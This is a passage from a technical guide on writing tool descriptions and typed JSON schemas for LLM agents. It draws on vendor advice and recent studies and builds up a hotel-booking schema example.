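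  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Customer number, such as C-204. Get it from shop_search_customers. An email address will not work."
      },
      "product_code": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Code from the catalogue, such as LAMP-3."
      },
      "quantity": {
        "type": "integer",
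        "description": "Number of units, from 1 to 20."
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "product_code", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

The new text covers six things:

- what the tool does, including side effects such as the charge
- when to use it, and when to use another tool instead
- what each argument means and what form it takes
- the tool's limits, here one product per call
- what comes back, and what a caller might expect but won't get
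- which values must come from another tool, here the customer number

Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool. Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version has five sentences, which specify that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange and that the tool returns the latest trade price in dollars and nothing else about the company. These details give a model no reason to use the tool for a Tokyo listing or for revenue figures.

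Some developers add an argument in which the model explains why it is making the call. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence. If the argument asks for step-by-step reasoning, Claude may refuse the request.

### Names

Claude's API allows up to 128 characters in a tool name, which is enough to include both the service and the action. Anthropic recommends starting with the service, as in `github_list_prs` and `slack_send_message`. For a service with many types of records, the name can also include the record type, as in `asana_projects_search` and `asana_users_search`. This helps prevent the name clashes that Microsoft's researchers found.

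In Anthropic's tests, whether a tool's name began or ended with the service noticeably affected results, and the better choice depended on the model. Anthropic gives no numbers and tells developers to run their own comparison. For argument names, it prefers `user_id` to `user`, which could mean a name, an email address or a number.

There is less evidence for rules about names than for rules about descriptions. All but one of the studies below changed only the descriptions, and the other replaced every name with a random identifier. Advice on naming therefore rests mainly on vendors' experience. Renaming a tool also takes more care than rewording its description, because the application's code has to change with it.

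### Two rewrites

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small omission can lead to a poor call. In a popular MCP server for Yahoo Finance, the description of the `get_historical_stock_prices` tool lists a `period` argument and then says "use period parameter or use start and end". It doesn't give the exact names of the start and end arguments or the date format. In the paper's scenario, a user asks what happened to a stock around last March. The model can't tell how to request those dates, so it uses `period` and fetches several years of prices. Having to read them all makes the answer slow and expensive.

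A modified copy of the server names the arguments `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd. The model then requests only the dates it needs. The scenario is an illustration, without measurements, but the tool is real, and the researchers found another trap when they ran it. A request for prices on 2 December 2020 alone returned nothing, because the end date has to be later than the start date. A description that deals with both problems might read:

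```text
Returns past prices for one stock. For particular dates, give
start_date and end_date as yyyy-mm-dd, and set end_date one day
after the last day you need. Use period (such as 1mo) only for a
stretch of time that ends today.
```

The other rewrite is for `publication_year.find`, a tool originally described as "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." In an example from *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation. The model enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the `work_title` argument, but that is the name of a theory, and the tool needs the title of a book. When the rewritten description specifies the full title, the model enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call succeeds.

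A type check would not have caught the wrong title, because both titles are strings. The new wording works only because the model learned in training which book contains the law. A description can specify what kind of value to supply, but the value itself has to come from the conversation, another tool or the model's training.

### How common poor descriptions are

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three small models from different companies scored each tool's description from 1 to 5 on six qualities: purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, explanation of the parameters, completeness and examples. An average below 3 on any quality counted as a defect, which the researchers call a "smell", software engineers' term for a sign of poor design. By this measure, 97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. The most common were missing limitations (89.8%) and missing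 usage guidelines (89.3%), and 56% of the descriptions didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Companies wrote no better descriptions than volunteers did; PayPal's official invoice tool, for example, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

Not everyone considers examples necessary in a tool description. If a lack of examples doesn't count as a defect, the share of tools without a defect rises only from 2.9% to 3.0%.

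In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the code for 10,831 servers, which can reveal descriptions that are false as well as incomplete. They sorted the problems into 18 types. The most common was a tool name that other tools also use, with 7,894 cases. In 3,449 cases the description gave an argument the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it left out what the tool returns.

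The two teams' figures differ widely on some points. Wang and colleagues found no indication of when to use the tool in 2,972 cases, about 27% of the servers, whereas Hasan and colleagues found this fault in 89% of tools. Both teams used models as judges, so the percentages depend heavily on how strictly the judges' instructions define a defect. Both still found the problem to be widespread.

### Effects on which tool the model chooses

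Wang and colleagues also tested whether these defects affect the model's choice. They took ten types of server and wrote several descriptions for each, good or poor in one of four respects, leaving the code unchanged. They then gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests, from the very short ("Read file.") to the fully specified, and recorded how often it chose each version. Random identifiers replaced the tool names, so only the descriptions could guide the choice.

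| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose and conditions of use | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear purpose mattered most for short requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 percentage points. For detailed requests the difference fell to 9.5 points, while the effect of completeness rose from 3.6 to 8.3 points. The result for accuracy is harder to interpret because the model could not check which descriptions were true. The accurate ones probably did better because they were more specific.

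In another experiment, the researchers formed ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars. They rewrote the descriptions of only one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests on average, and for at least 65% in every group. The rewritten descriptions were about as long as the originals, so length doesn't explain the result.

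The researchers compare this 72% with 20%, the share each of the five servers would get if the model chose at random. They don't report how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, so its starting share may have been higher or lower than 20%. All five servers could do the job, so none of the choices was wrong. The experiment shows that wording strongly influences a model's choice, but not that users got better answers. A dishonest author could use this influence to attract calls.

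### Effects on whether the agent finishes the task

Hasan and colleagues measured task success on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, maps and web search, after having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the tool descriptions. They first ran the tools by hand and gave GPT-4.1-mini the records, including failed calls, so that it had real examples and limitations to draw on. Four models then attempted the tasks with the new descriptions.

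| Model | Success with original descriptions | Success with fuller descriptions | Average steps, original | Average steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, or about six more completed tasks in every hundred, but the number of steps also rose by a median of 67.46%.

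The new descriptions may not add that many steps, though. To save money, the researchers ran the original descriptions only with Qwen3-Next. For the other three models, they used results from the benchmark's own paper, which may have had a somewhat different set-up. Only Qwen3-Next allows a direct comparison, and it took 26% fewer steps with the new descriptions. Its versions included only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, because its context window couldn't hold the rest. This result is the study's best evidence that better descriptions help, and it suggests that they needn't be complete to do so.

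Performance also fell in four of the study's 24 cases (16.67%), where a case is one model in one task area, and improved in 13. Judging by the percentages, three of the four declines were a single task each. The fourth, GLM-4.5 in web search, was five tasks out of 55, but the researchers had also switched search servers. The results therefore give little reason to fear that a fuller description will do harm. Finance improved with all four models, by 15 to 32.5 points, while web search improved with only one.

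### Having a model rewrite the descriptions

Few developers have time to write hundreds of careful descriptions, so several teams have had models do it. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite descriptions of tools it has never seen, using a method they call Trace-Free+. A trace is a record of an agent's calls and their results, which can show, for example, that a date in the wrong format caused an error. Early in training, most examples included a summary of such traces. Later, 90% did not, so the model had to learn what good descriptions usually contain. In use, it receives only the tool's name, schema and old description.

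The researchers expected good descriptions to share a few patterns, and identified five. They counted how many media and finance tools had each pattern before and after rewriting. For comparison, they also had a model rewrite the descriptions using guidelines that began with Anthropic's published advice.

| Pattern | Original | Guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use the tool and when not to | 3.3% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
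| Values that must come from another tool | 0.3% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| What the tool returns | 11.6% | 98.6% | 27.0% |
| Permitted values and formats | 9.9% | 87.9% | 94.2% |
| Arguments that depend on each other | 0.3% | 8.5% | 17.1% |

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on requests that need several tools rose from 33.5% with the original descriptions to 41.5% with the guidelines and 44.6% with Trace-Free+. A request counted as a success only if the agent got every step right. On requests that need only one tool, the success rate was 59.2% with the original descriptions, 61.6% with the guidelines and 60.7% with Trace-Free+. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore came from following the written guidelines, which requires no training. Trace-Free+ had a larger lead on tools for a film database, where success rose from 49.5% to 58.0% with the guidelines and 74.9% with Trace-Free+.

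The advantage grew as the researchers gave the agent more tools to choose from. They added up to 150 tools to each request, about 90% of them picked at random from unrelated categories. Performance fell with both sets of descriptions, but the fall was 29.23% smaller with Trace-Free+. On average across the different numbers of added tools, the agent's success rate was 60.89% higher in relative terms with Trace-Free+ than with the original descriptions, so a rate of 20% would become about 32%.

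The gains were much smaller on version 2 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), ranging from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One likely reason is that wording has less influence when the model has few tools to choose from, and BFCL offers only about 1.5 per request in one part of the test and three in the other.

A model that rewrites descriptions without calling the tools can also make things up. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't measure how often it happens. One of their examples is a tool that scores how walkable an address is. The original description specifies a "URL encoded" address, with spaces and special characters replaced by codes, but the rewritten one forbids this encoding. They present the change as a correction, though the model made it without calling the service.

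### How much repeated rewriting adds

Seeing the mistakes a model makes with a tool reduces the guesswork in writing the tool's description. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, its developers noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse. They fixed this by changing the tool's description.

Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tested how much such feedback helps at Microsoft. Their agent for workplace group chats sends each request to one or more of nine "skills", which work like tools and have the same kind of description. The researchers collected requests that the agent had wrongly sent to a skill and requests that it had wrongly failed to send there. They showed these mistakes to a model and asked it to rewrite the skill's description, either once or in up to ten rounds. They then tested the agent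 on 372 other requests, replacing one skill's description at a time.

The researchers measured the results with F1, a score that falls when the agent uses the wrong skill or misses the right one. The company's hand-tuned descriptions scored 79.4%, while a single rewrite and repeated rewriting both averaged 79.2%. Random variation between runs was about 0.8 points, so the three are effectively equal. The automatic method mainly saved labour, taking 3.8 minutes to tune one skill compared with 120 minutes by hand, though the researchers timed only one skill.

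But this test couldn't have shown a large difference, because eight of the nine descriptions stayed the same each time, and even descriptions that a model wrote from the skill's name alone scored 78.4%. The researchers found more room for improvement in ToolBench, a public collection of about 16,000 tools with very short descriptions, where the software first searched the whole collection for 20 candidates. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, which raised F1 by 4.45 points, compared with 4.65 after ten rounds and 5.07 after thirty.

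Rewriting without feedback improved F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points when the software had to search the collection, but lowered it by 0.8 to 1.4 points when the agent chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools. Guo and colleagues also used small sets of tools, yet their guidelines helped. This may be because their rewriting model had the schema and the old description, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe prompting theirs with only the name.

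An Amazon team gained more from repeated editing. In *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) had a model edit, in turn, the summaries used to search for tools, the descriptions used to choose among them, and the explanations of their parameters. After each edit they reran a set of tasks and kept the change only if the results improved. With 30 tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on the tasks used for editing rose from 60% to 80% within the first two rounds and reached 95% after the third. It also reached 95% on separate test tasks.

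These results don't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues, who measured only the choice of tool. Li and colleagues also edited the parameters, and some of the original schemas had none. For example, a tool that checks whether a number is a power of two had no field for the number. Filling such gaps brings large gains, and a tool with a proper schema wouldn't benefit as much.

The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' results on BFCL, where correct tool selection rose from 69.1% to 96.9%. They edited their descriptions in response to the benchmark's own answers, and they describe a separate test set only for their other benchmark. Guo and colleagues gained at most 2.4 points on a version of BFCL, with tools their model hadn't seen.

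Better wording also can't separate two tools that do the same thing. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a skill that searches company knowledge, including information about people, alongside another that searches for people. They suggest that more rewriting won't fix a description if it greatly improves results on the requests used for feedback but not on new ones. In that case the developer should change what the tools do. The evidence for this warning sign is weak, since it comes from two skills, and the rewritten description of the knowledge skill scored 1.6 points above the hand-tuned one in the main test. The advice is still sensible, because no description will help if an intern couldn't choose between the two tools after reading their code.

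### How long a description should be

Anthropic's advice to write "extremely detailed" descriptions conflicts with the need to save tokens. Sixty extra tokens for each of 50 tools add 3,000 tokens to every request. Hasan and colleagues tested whether shorter versions would do, using five combinations of model and task area. They report percentages for each combination. Converted into tasks and added up, these give the following totals:

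| Content of the descriptions | Tasks solved, out of 192 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 57 |
| Everything except examples | 52 |
| Purpose and usage guidelines | 52 |
| Purpose and examples | 50 |
| Purpose and limitations | 49 |
| Purpose and explanation of the parameters | 40 |

The longest descriptions did best overall, but descriptions with just a purpose and some usage guidelines did almost as well. Parameter explanations added the least, perhaps because the schema already contains some of the same information. The totals come from one run of each combination, so a difference of a few tasks could be due to chance.

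The best version also varied by task. In finance, GPT-4.1 solved 27 of 40 tasks with only the purpose and guidelines and 23 with the full description. The researchers traced this to the stock-price tool, whose guidelines gave precise instructions, such as setting the end date a day late, while its model-written limitations included a vague warning about a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation". On map tasks, the same model solved 14 of 45 with the full description and 9 with the shorter version.

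Li and colleagues' edits show that a few words can change how a model uses a tool. One tool's original description offered product information "for a specific product ID". When a user asked about two products, the model could put both in one call. The new version says "for a single product ID per call" and is hardly any longer. Wang and colleagues found that conciseness affected the model's choice by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a clear purpose.

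Together, the studies don't support a target length. Three or four sentences is a reasonable start for most tools because they can cover the tool's purpose, when to use it and its main limitation. A further sentence is worth adding if it would change which tool the model calls or what arguments it supplies. Developers should delete vague warnings, especially ones a model wrote, and check the remaining claims against the tool.

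### Whether to include examples

An example can be as short as "such as C-204" in the description of an argument. Claude's API also has an optional `input_examples` field for complete sets of arguments. Suppose that the shop's order tool can also wrap gifts:

```json
"input_examples": [
  {"customer_id": "C-204", "product_code": "LAMP-3", "quantity": 2},
  {
    "customer_id": "C-377",
    "product_code": "VASE-1",
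    "quantity": 1,
    "gift_wrap": true,
    "gift_note": "Happy birthday, Ana"
  }
]
```

These examples show that most orders leave out the gift fields and that a note goes with wrapping. Every example has to match the schema, or the API rejects the request. According to Anthropic, a simple example adds about 20 to 50 tokens and one with nested objects about 100 to 200. The field for examples doesn't work with tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search.

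Anthropic recommends adding examples for complex arguments, after the developer has written a good description. In its internal tests, examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Hasan and colleagues found a much smaller effect. When they removed examples, solved tasks fell from 57 to 52, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that developers can leave examples out, but with only 19 to 55 tasks per combination, their test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

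The two tests also measured different things. Anthropic tested whether the model filled in difficult arguments correctly, while Hasan and colleagues tested whether it finished whole tasks, many of which involve simple arguments or fail for other reasons. Hasan and colleagues also put their examples in the description and included failed calls, whereas `input_examples` contains only valid arguments. Both results would make sense if examples help mainly with complicated inputs.

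OpenAI recommends examples for recurring mistakes but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse, though it doesn't publish a test of this. Hasan and colleagues' results can't confirm or rule out this effect, because they come mostly from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder, which don't reason before they answer. A cautious developer using a current reasoning model would start with short examples of formats in the argument descriptions, add full examples if the model still gets the structure of its calls wrong, and keep them only if they reduce the errors.

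## Typing the parameters

A description explains in words what an argument should contain. A schema can express part of this in a form that software can also check. With `"type": "integer"`, for example, the model can see that a whole number belongs in the field, and the application can reject anything else. The hotel booking tool below makes no use of this, because every argument is a free string:

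```json
{
  "name": "book_room",
  "description": "Books a hotel room.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user": {"type": "string"},
      "hotel": {"type": "string"},
      "dates": {"type": "string"},
      "arrival": {"type": "string"},
      "guests": {"type": "string"},
      "room": {"type": "string"},
      "breakfast": {"type": "string"},
      "max_price": {"type": "string"},
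      "extras": {"type": "string"},
      "payment": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

This call passes the schema, though a booking system could use almost none of its values:

```json
{
  "user": "Ana",
  "hotel": "the one near the station",
  "dates": "03/04, two nights",
  "arrival": "6",
  "guests": "two",
  "room": "a double if possible",
  "breakfast": "no",
  "max_price": "150",
  "extras": "cot and parking",
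  "payment": "invoice"
}
```

### Numbers and booleans

Changing `guests` to `{"type": "integer"}` rules out `"two"`. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives a similar example: a booking system needs a whole number of passengers, but without strict mode Claude might supply `"two"` or `"2"`. The type `number` also allows 2.5, so it suits a price better than a guest count.

Changing `breakfast` to `{"type": "boolean"}` rules out the string `"no"`. Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty string as true, so a plain `if` test on `"no"` would order the breakfast. Phone numbers and postcodes should stay strings, even when they are all digits, because converting them to integers drops any leading zeros.

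Wrong types used to be a common problem. In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025), most errors in running the tools came from arguments with the wrong type or value. Current models break the schema less often. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The others followed it but contained a wrong value.

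In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same rules either as prose or as JSON Schema. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones. This is weak evidence because the model was tiny and completed no tasks in either format, but it supports the same conclusion. With a strong model, a schema helps most when it makes a wrong value impossible or shows which value is right.

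### Enums for closed lists

The hotel has three types of room, so the schema can list them:

```json
"room_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["single", "double", "family"]}
```

Limiting a parameter to a fixed list of values rules out free text such as `"a double if possible"`. It also helps the model match the user's words to an allowed value. In an example from Cohere's *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)*, a field accepts only `customer` or `supplier`. When the user asks for "vendor contacts", the model picks `supplier`.

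An enum can also exclude strings that look reasonable. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on 300 made-up restaurant orders. One customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu, and Qwen3 accepted the order. Its output matched the schema, so the schema evidently allowed any text for extras. An enum of the available extras would have blocked the pineapple, but a model might then have chosen a different extra, so it also needs a way to decline or ask a question. The best model got only 81.3% of orders exactly right, although all of its output was valid.

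In *How to build great tools for AI agents* (2025), Sharma recommends listing a parameter's allowed values in an enum rather than in its description. Sharma works at Composio, which supplies ready-made tools for agents, and reports that tool failures there fell almost tenfold after the company applied a set of such recommendations. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of enums, and no published experiment appears to compare enums with free text. The advice therefore rests on practice and on the fact that a model can't send an unlisted value if the provider enforces the list.

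### Dates, times and money

JSON has no date type, so a date has to be a string in an agreed format:

```json
"check_in": {
  "type": "string",
  "format": "date",
  "description": "Date of the first night, as yyyy-mm-dd."
},
"nights": {"type": "integer"}
```

The `date` format rules out values such as `"03/04, two nights"`. By default, though, JSON Schema treats `format` as an annotation and doesn't check values against it, so the developer may have to turn on validation. In Cohere's hotel example, the model converts "Dec 2 2024" to `2024-12-02`. The format doesn't show whether a user who typed 03/04 meant 3 April or 4 March. If the user says "next Friday", the model needs today's date, which the application can put in the prompt.

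The original call gives the arrival time as `"6"`. The standard format `date-time` would require something like `2027-04-03T18:00:00+01:00`, so the model would have to work out Lisbon's offset from universal time on that date. Since the arrival time is in the hotel's time zone, the tool can accept a local time, such as `18:00`, and its code can add the time zone. A tool that schedules video calls would need another field for a zone name such as `Europe/Lisbon`.

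The price limit of `"150"` could be in euros or dollars, and for one night or the whole stay. Naming the field `max_price_per_night_eur` removes both ambiguities, but if the user gives a limit in dollars, the model has to convert it at an exchange rate it may not know. A safer schema has one field for the amount and an enum field for the currency, and leaves the conversion to code. The same applies to weights and distances. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, has separate tasks for copying a value and for converting one, such as pounds to kilograms.

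### Identifiers and names

Naming the parameters `customer_id` and `hotel_id` instead of `user` and `hotel` makes clear that the tool needs exact references, such as `C-204` and `H-0412`. A hotel may have several customers called Ana, and a search for "the one near the station" may return any of several hotels.

The drawback is an extra call to look up each identifier. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, using 168 simulated tools for thermostats, calendars and other devices and services. They rewrote the tool definitions in many ways without changing what the tools could do, and had models attempt the same 2,748 tasks with each version. In one version, the model had to look up a reference for one of the arguments before making the main call. Models that could manage the extra step did at least as well as with the original tools, while others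 did worse.

A name should end in `_id` only if the value is an identifier. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models two email tools that differed only in the name of one argument. When the argument was named `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool 1% to 10% of the time. When `recipient_id` was replaced with `receiver`, they chose that tool 35% to 51% of the time. The users had given email addresses, which don't look like IDs. Adding the same description to both fields removed the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the models filled in the arguments correctly, but a field that takes an email address should still have a name like `customer_email`.

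Identifiers can also be too readable. A model that has seen `lisbon-station` might guess that `porto-station` exists. For references such as a shopping basket's identifier, the Model Context Protocol therefore recommends strings with no visible structure. It also advises servers to check on every call that the user has permission to use the reference.

### Arrays, objects and flat fields

The value `"cot and parking"` contains two extras, which code would have to separate. An array keeps them apart:

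```json
"extras": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cot", "parking", "late_checkout"]}
}
```

If a customer wants two rooms and a cot in only one, a single list of extras can't show which room gets the cot. The tool needs either an array of room objects or, more simply, one call per room. An array doesn't guarantee a correct call. In Li's restaurant test, a customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado". The output format allowed two items, but Qwen3 returned one item with a quantity of two and avocado in both.

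Sharma reports a general consensus that simple types work better than objects where a flat list of fields would do. Experiments suggest that the amount of nesting matters. When Liu and colleagues wrapped some of a tool's arguments in one object, the success rate changed by at most four percentage points for each of nine models. *SO-Bench* (2025) tested much deeper schemas, though for extracting data from images rather than calling tools. All the models got fewer values right as depth increased. Beyond six levels, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced valid output more than 95% of the time, but a small model's rate of valid output fell by about 40%.

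Flat fields can also affect whether the model picks the tool. When Li, Qiao and Gao offered several tools for reporting a software issue, the models chose one with separate fields over one with a single object in at least 93% of trials. For a similar tool, most models preferred separate `owner` and `repo` fields to one `repository` field. This preference weakened in all five models, and reversed in one, when the user had written the two together as `owner/repo`, which suggests that fields should match how users supply the information.

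### Ranges and patterns

Types still allow a booking for zero guests or 400 nights. Numeric limits rule these out:

```json
"guests": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 6},
"nights": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 30}
```

For strings, `pattern` gives a regular expression that the value must match. In Cohere's example, a product code must have three capital letters followed by four digits. The user types "7374 hgY", and the model sends `HGY7374`. The pattern helps the model repair a jumbled code, but it could also lead a model to turn a mistaken code into a valid-looking one for another product. The software behind the tool still has to check that the product exists and, if the result is surprising, confirm it with the user.

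Providers differ in which of these limits they enforce, so an important limit should also appear in the description. If a value breaks a limit, the Model Context Protocol advises returning an error that the model can read and use to correct the value.

### Missing values, null and defaults

Suppose a second tool changes existing bookings and has a `note` field. The tool should keep the current note if a call leaves the field out, and delete the note if the call contains `"note": null`. A default is a value that the tool's code fills in when the field is missing. The JSON Schema keyword `default` only documents that value, so the developer has to write the code that applies it.

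OpenAI's strict mode removes one of these options because it requires every field to be present. To make a field optional, the developer allows `null`:

```json
"arrival_time": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "Hotel's local time, such as 18:00. Null if the user gives none."
}
```

The tool for changing bookings could then no longer distinguish "keep the note" from "delete the note", so it would need another field, such as an enum with `keep`, `replace` and `delete`. OpenAI's example of an optional enum allows the type `null` but doesn't include `null` in the list of permitted values, so a standard JSON Schema validator would reject a null there. Developers who check arguments themselves should add `null` to the list.

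For an optional field, the model has to decide whether to fill it and what to put in it. If the definition covers only what to put in the field, an invented value is as valid as leaving it empty. When a user asks for a room for two, the model might add a price limit of 100 euros that the user never set, and the booking could fail because of it. Yu and colleagues describe calls in which all the expected values are right but the model has added fields that don't belong, and one family of their correction methods removes such fields.

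*Agent Seer* (2026) compared seven MCP servers and found lower tool-calling scores on servers whose tools had more parameters (a correlation of −0.60) or a larger share of optional parameters (−0.66). Across 222 individual tools, both correlations were weaker, at about −0.3. Complex services may have harder tasks, so these figures don't prove that removing optional parameters would help.

Required fields can cause the same problem, as with the weather request that didn't include a place. In *When2Call* (2025), a benchmark on when to use tools, the correct response in such cases is to ask a follow-up question. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its guide that its small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". The practical remedy is to remove fields that few users need and explain when to leave the others empty. For `breakfast`, the description could be "False unless the user asks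 for it."

### Contradictory arguments

OpenAI illustrates its advice against schemas that can express an invalid call with `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`. The two booleans allow four combinations, but a light has only two states. A call with both set to true is a contradiction, and one with both set to false has no clear meaning. A single field solves the problem:

```json
"state": {"type": "string", "enum": ["on", "off"]}
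```

The booking tool could have the same flaw. If it had `check_in`, `check_out` and `nights`, a model could request 3 April to 5 April and three nights. With only `check_in` and `nights`, the request can't contradict itself, and check-out can't come before check-in.

### Rules that link parameters

Composio found in its logs that agents often failed when they used Firecrawl, a web scraping service. Agents correctly chose `json` as the output format but left out the `jsonOptions` argument, which that format requires. Composio added "If format is json, jsonOptions is required" to the schema's description. According to Sharma, the failures then stopped, though he gives no counts. Yu and colleagues found similar rules in cloud networking APIs, whose public schemas rarely express them in machine-readable form. For example, one API requires a `NextHopId` only if `NextHopType` is `RouterInterface`.

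JSON Schema can express the rule with a condition. A simplified scraping tool might use this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "url": {"type": "string"},
    "format": {"type": "string", "enum": ["markdown", "json"]},
    "jsonOptions": {"type": "object"}
  },
  "required": ["url", "format"],
  "if": {"properties": {"format": {"const": "json"}}},
  "then": {"required": ["jsonOptions"]}
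}
```

A union of object types does the same job by listing each permitted combination:

```json
"output": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"format": {"const": "markdown"}},
      "required": ["format"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "format": {"const": "json"},
        "jsonOptions": {"type": "object"}
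      },
      "required": ["format", "jsonOptions"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

Both versions rule out `json` without its options if the software supports these keywords. Liu and colleagues avoided `oneOf`, which is similar to `anyOf`, because the programs that read tool calls don't handle it reliably.

Another solution is to have two tools, `scrape_as_markdown` and `scrape_as_json`, with `jsonOptions` required only in the second. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this approach. When they turned argument values into separate tools, making about ten times as many, success rates hardly changed. When they merged all 13 to 18 tools in each area into one, the success rate fell by a median of 19 percentage points.

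They also tried three ways of arranging the merged tool's arguments. The flat version has an `operation` field and a long list of optional fields, each labelled with the operation it belongs to. The nested version puts the arguments of all the operations in one shared object. In the union version, each operation has its own object, and the model fills in exactly one. These are the results for four of the models:

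| Model | Success with separate tools | Change, flat | Change, nested | Change, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 points | −45 points | −74 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No arrangement worked well for every model. The nested version did badly throughout, but probably not because of nesting itself, since wrapping a single tool's arguments had little effect. Unlike the other two versions, it uses a shared object that doesn't show which arguments go with which operation. Merging did less harm when the groups were small and the operations related. With flat arguments, merging such groups lowered the two newest models' scores by at most two points.

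The easiest way to convey a rule is to state it in the description. This works with any provider, but the model can still break the rule. The approach suits rules that are awkward to express in other ways. For example, the memory service mem0 requires at least one of four identifiers, and Composio repeats this requirement in each identifier's description.

Sometimes a better schema removes the need for a rule. In the booking tool, payment by invoice requires a company number. A single `invoice_company_id` field can replace separate `payment` and `company_id` fields, with null meaning that the hotel should charge the customer's card. The price limit and its currency also belong together, so they can go in one object that is either complete or null.

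### The finished schema

After all these changes, the booking tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_room",
  "description": "Books one hotel room for an existing customer.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {"type": "string", "description": "From find_customer, such as C-204."},
      "hotel_id": {"type": "string", "description": "From search_hotels, such as H-0412."},
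      "check_in": {"type": "string", "format": "date", "description": "Date of the first night, as yyyy-mm-dd."},
      "nights": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 30},
      "arrival_time": {"type": ["string", "null"], "description": "Hotel's local time, such as 18:00. Null if the user gives none."},
      "guests": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 6},
      "room_type": {"type": "string", "enum": ["single", "double", "family"]},
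      "breakfast": {"type": "boolean", "description": "False unless the user asks for it."},
      "price_limit": {
        "type": ["object", "null"],
        "description": "Null unless the user sets a limit.",
        "properties": {
          "amount_per_night": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
          "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]}
        },
        "required": ["amount_per_night", "currency"],
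        "additionalProperties": false
      },
      "extras": {
        "type": "array",
        "description": "Empty unless the user asks for any.",
        "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cot", "parking", "late_checkout"]}
      },
      "invoice_company_id": {"type": ["string", "null"], "description": "Company to invoice. Null to charge the customer's card."}
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "hotel_id", "check_in", "nights", "arrival_time", "guests", "room_type", "breakfast", "price_limit", "extras", "invoice_company_id"],
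    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A model can still pick the wrong Ana or the wrong month, and no schema can prevent that.

### Generating the schema from code

Developers who write such a schema by hand have to keep it in step with the code that receives the arguments. Pydantic can generate the schema from a Python class and check incoming arguments against the same class:

```python
from datetime import date
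from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

class BookRoom(BaseModel):
    check_in: date = Field(description="Date of the first night.")
    nights: int = Field(ge=1, le=30)
    room_type: Literal["single", "double", "family"]
    arrival_time: str | None = Field(description="Hotel's local time.")

schema = BookRoom.model_json_schema()
```

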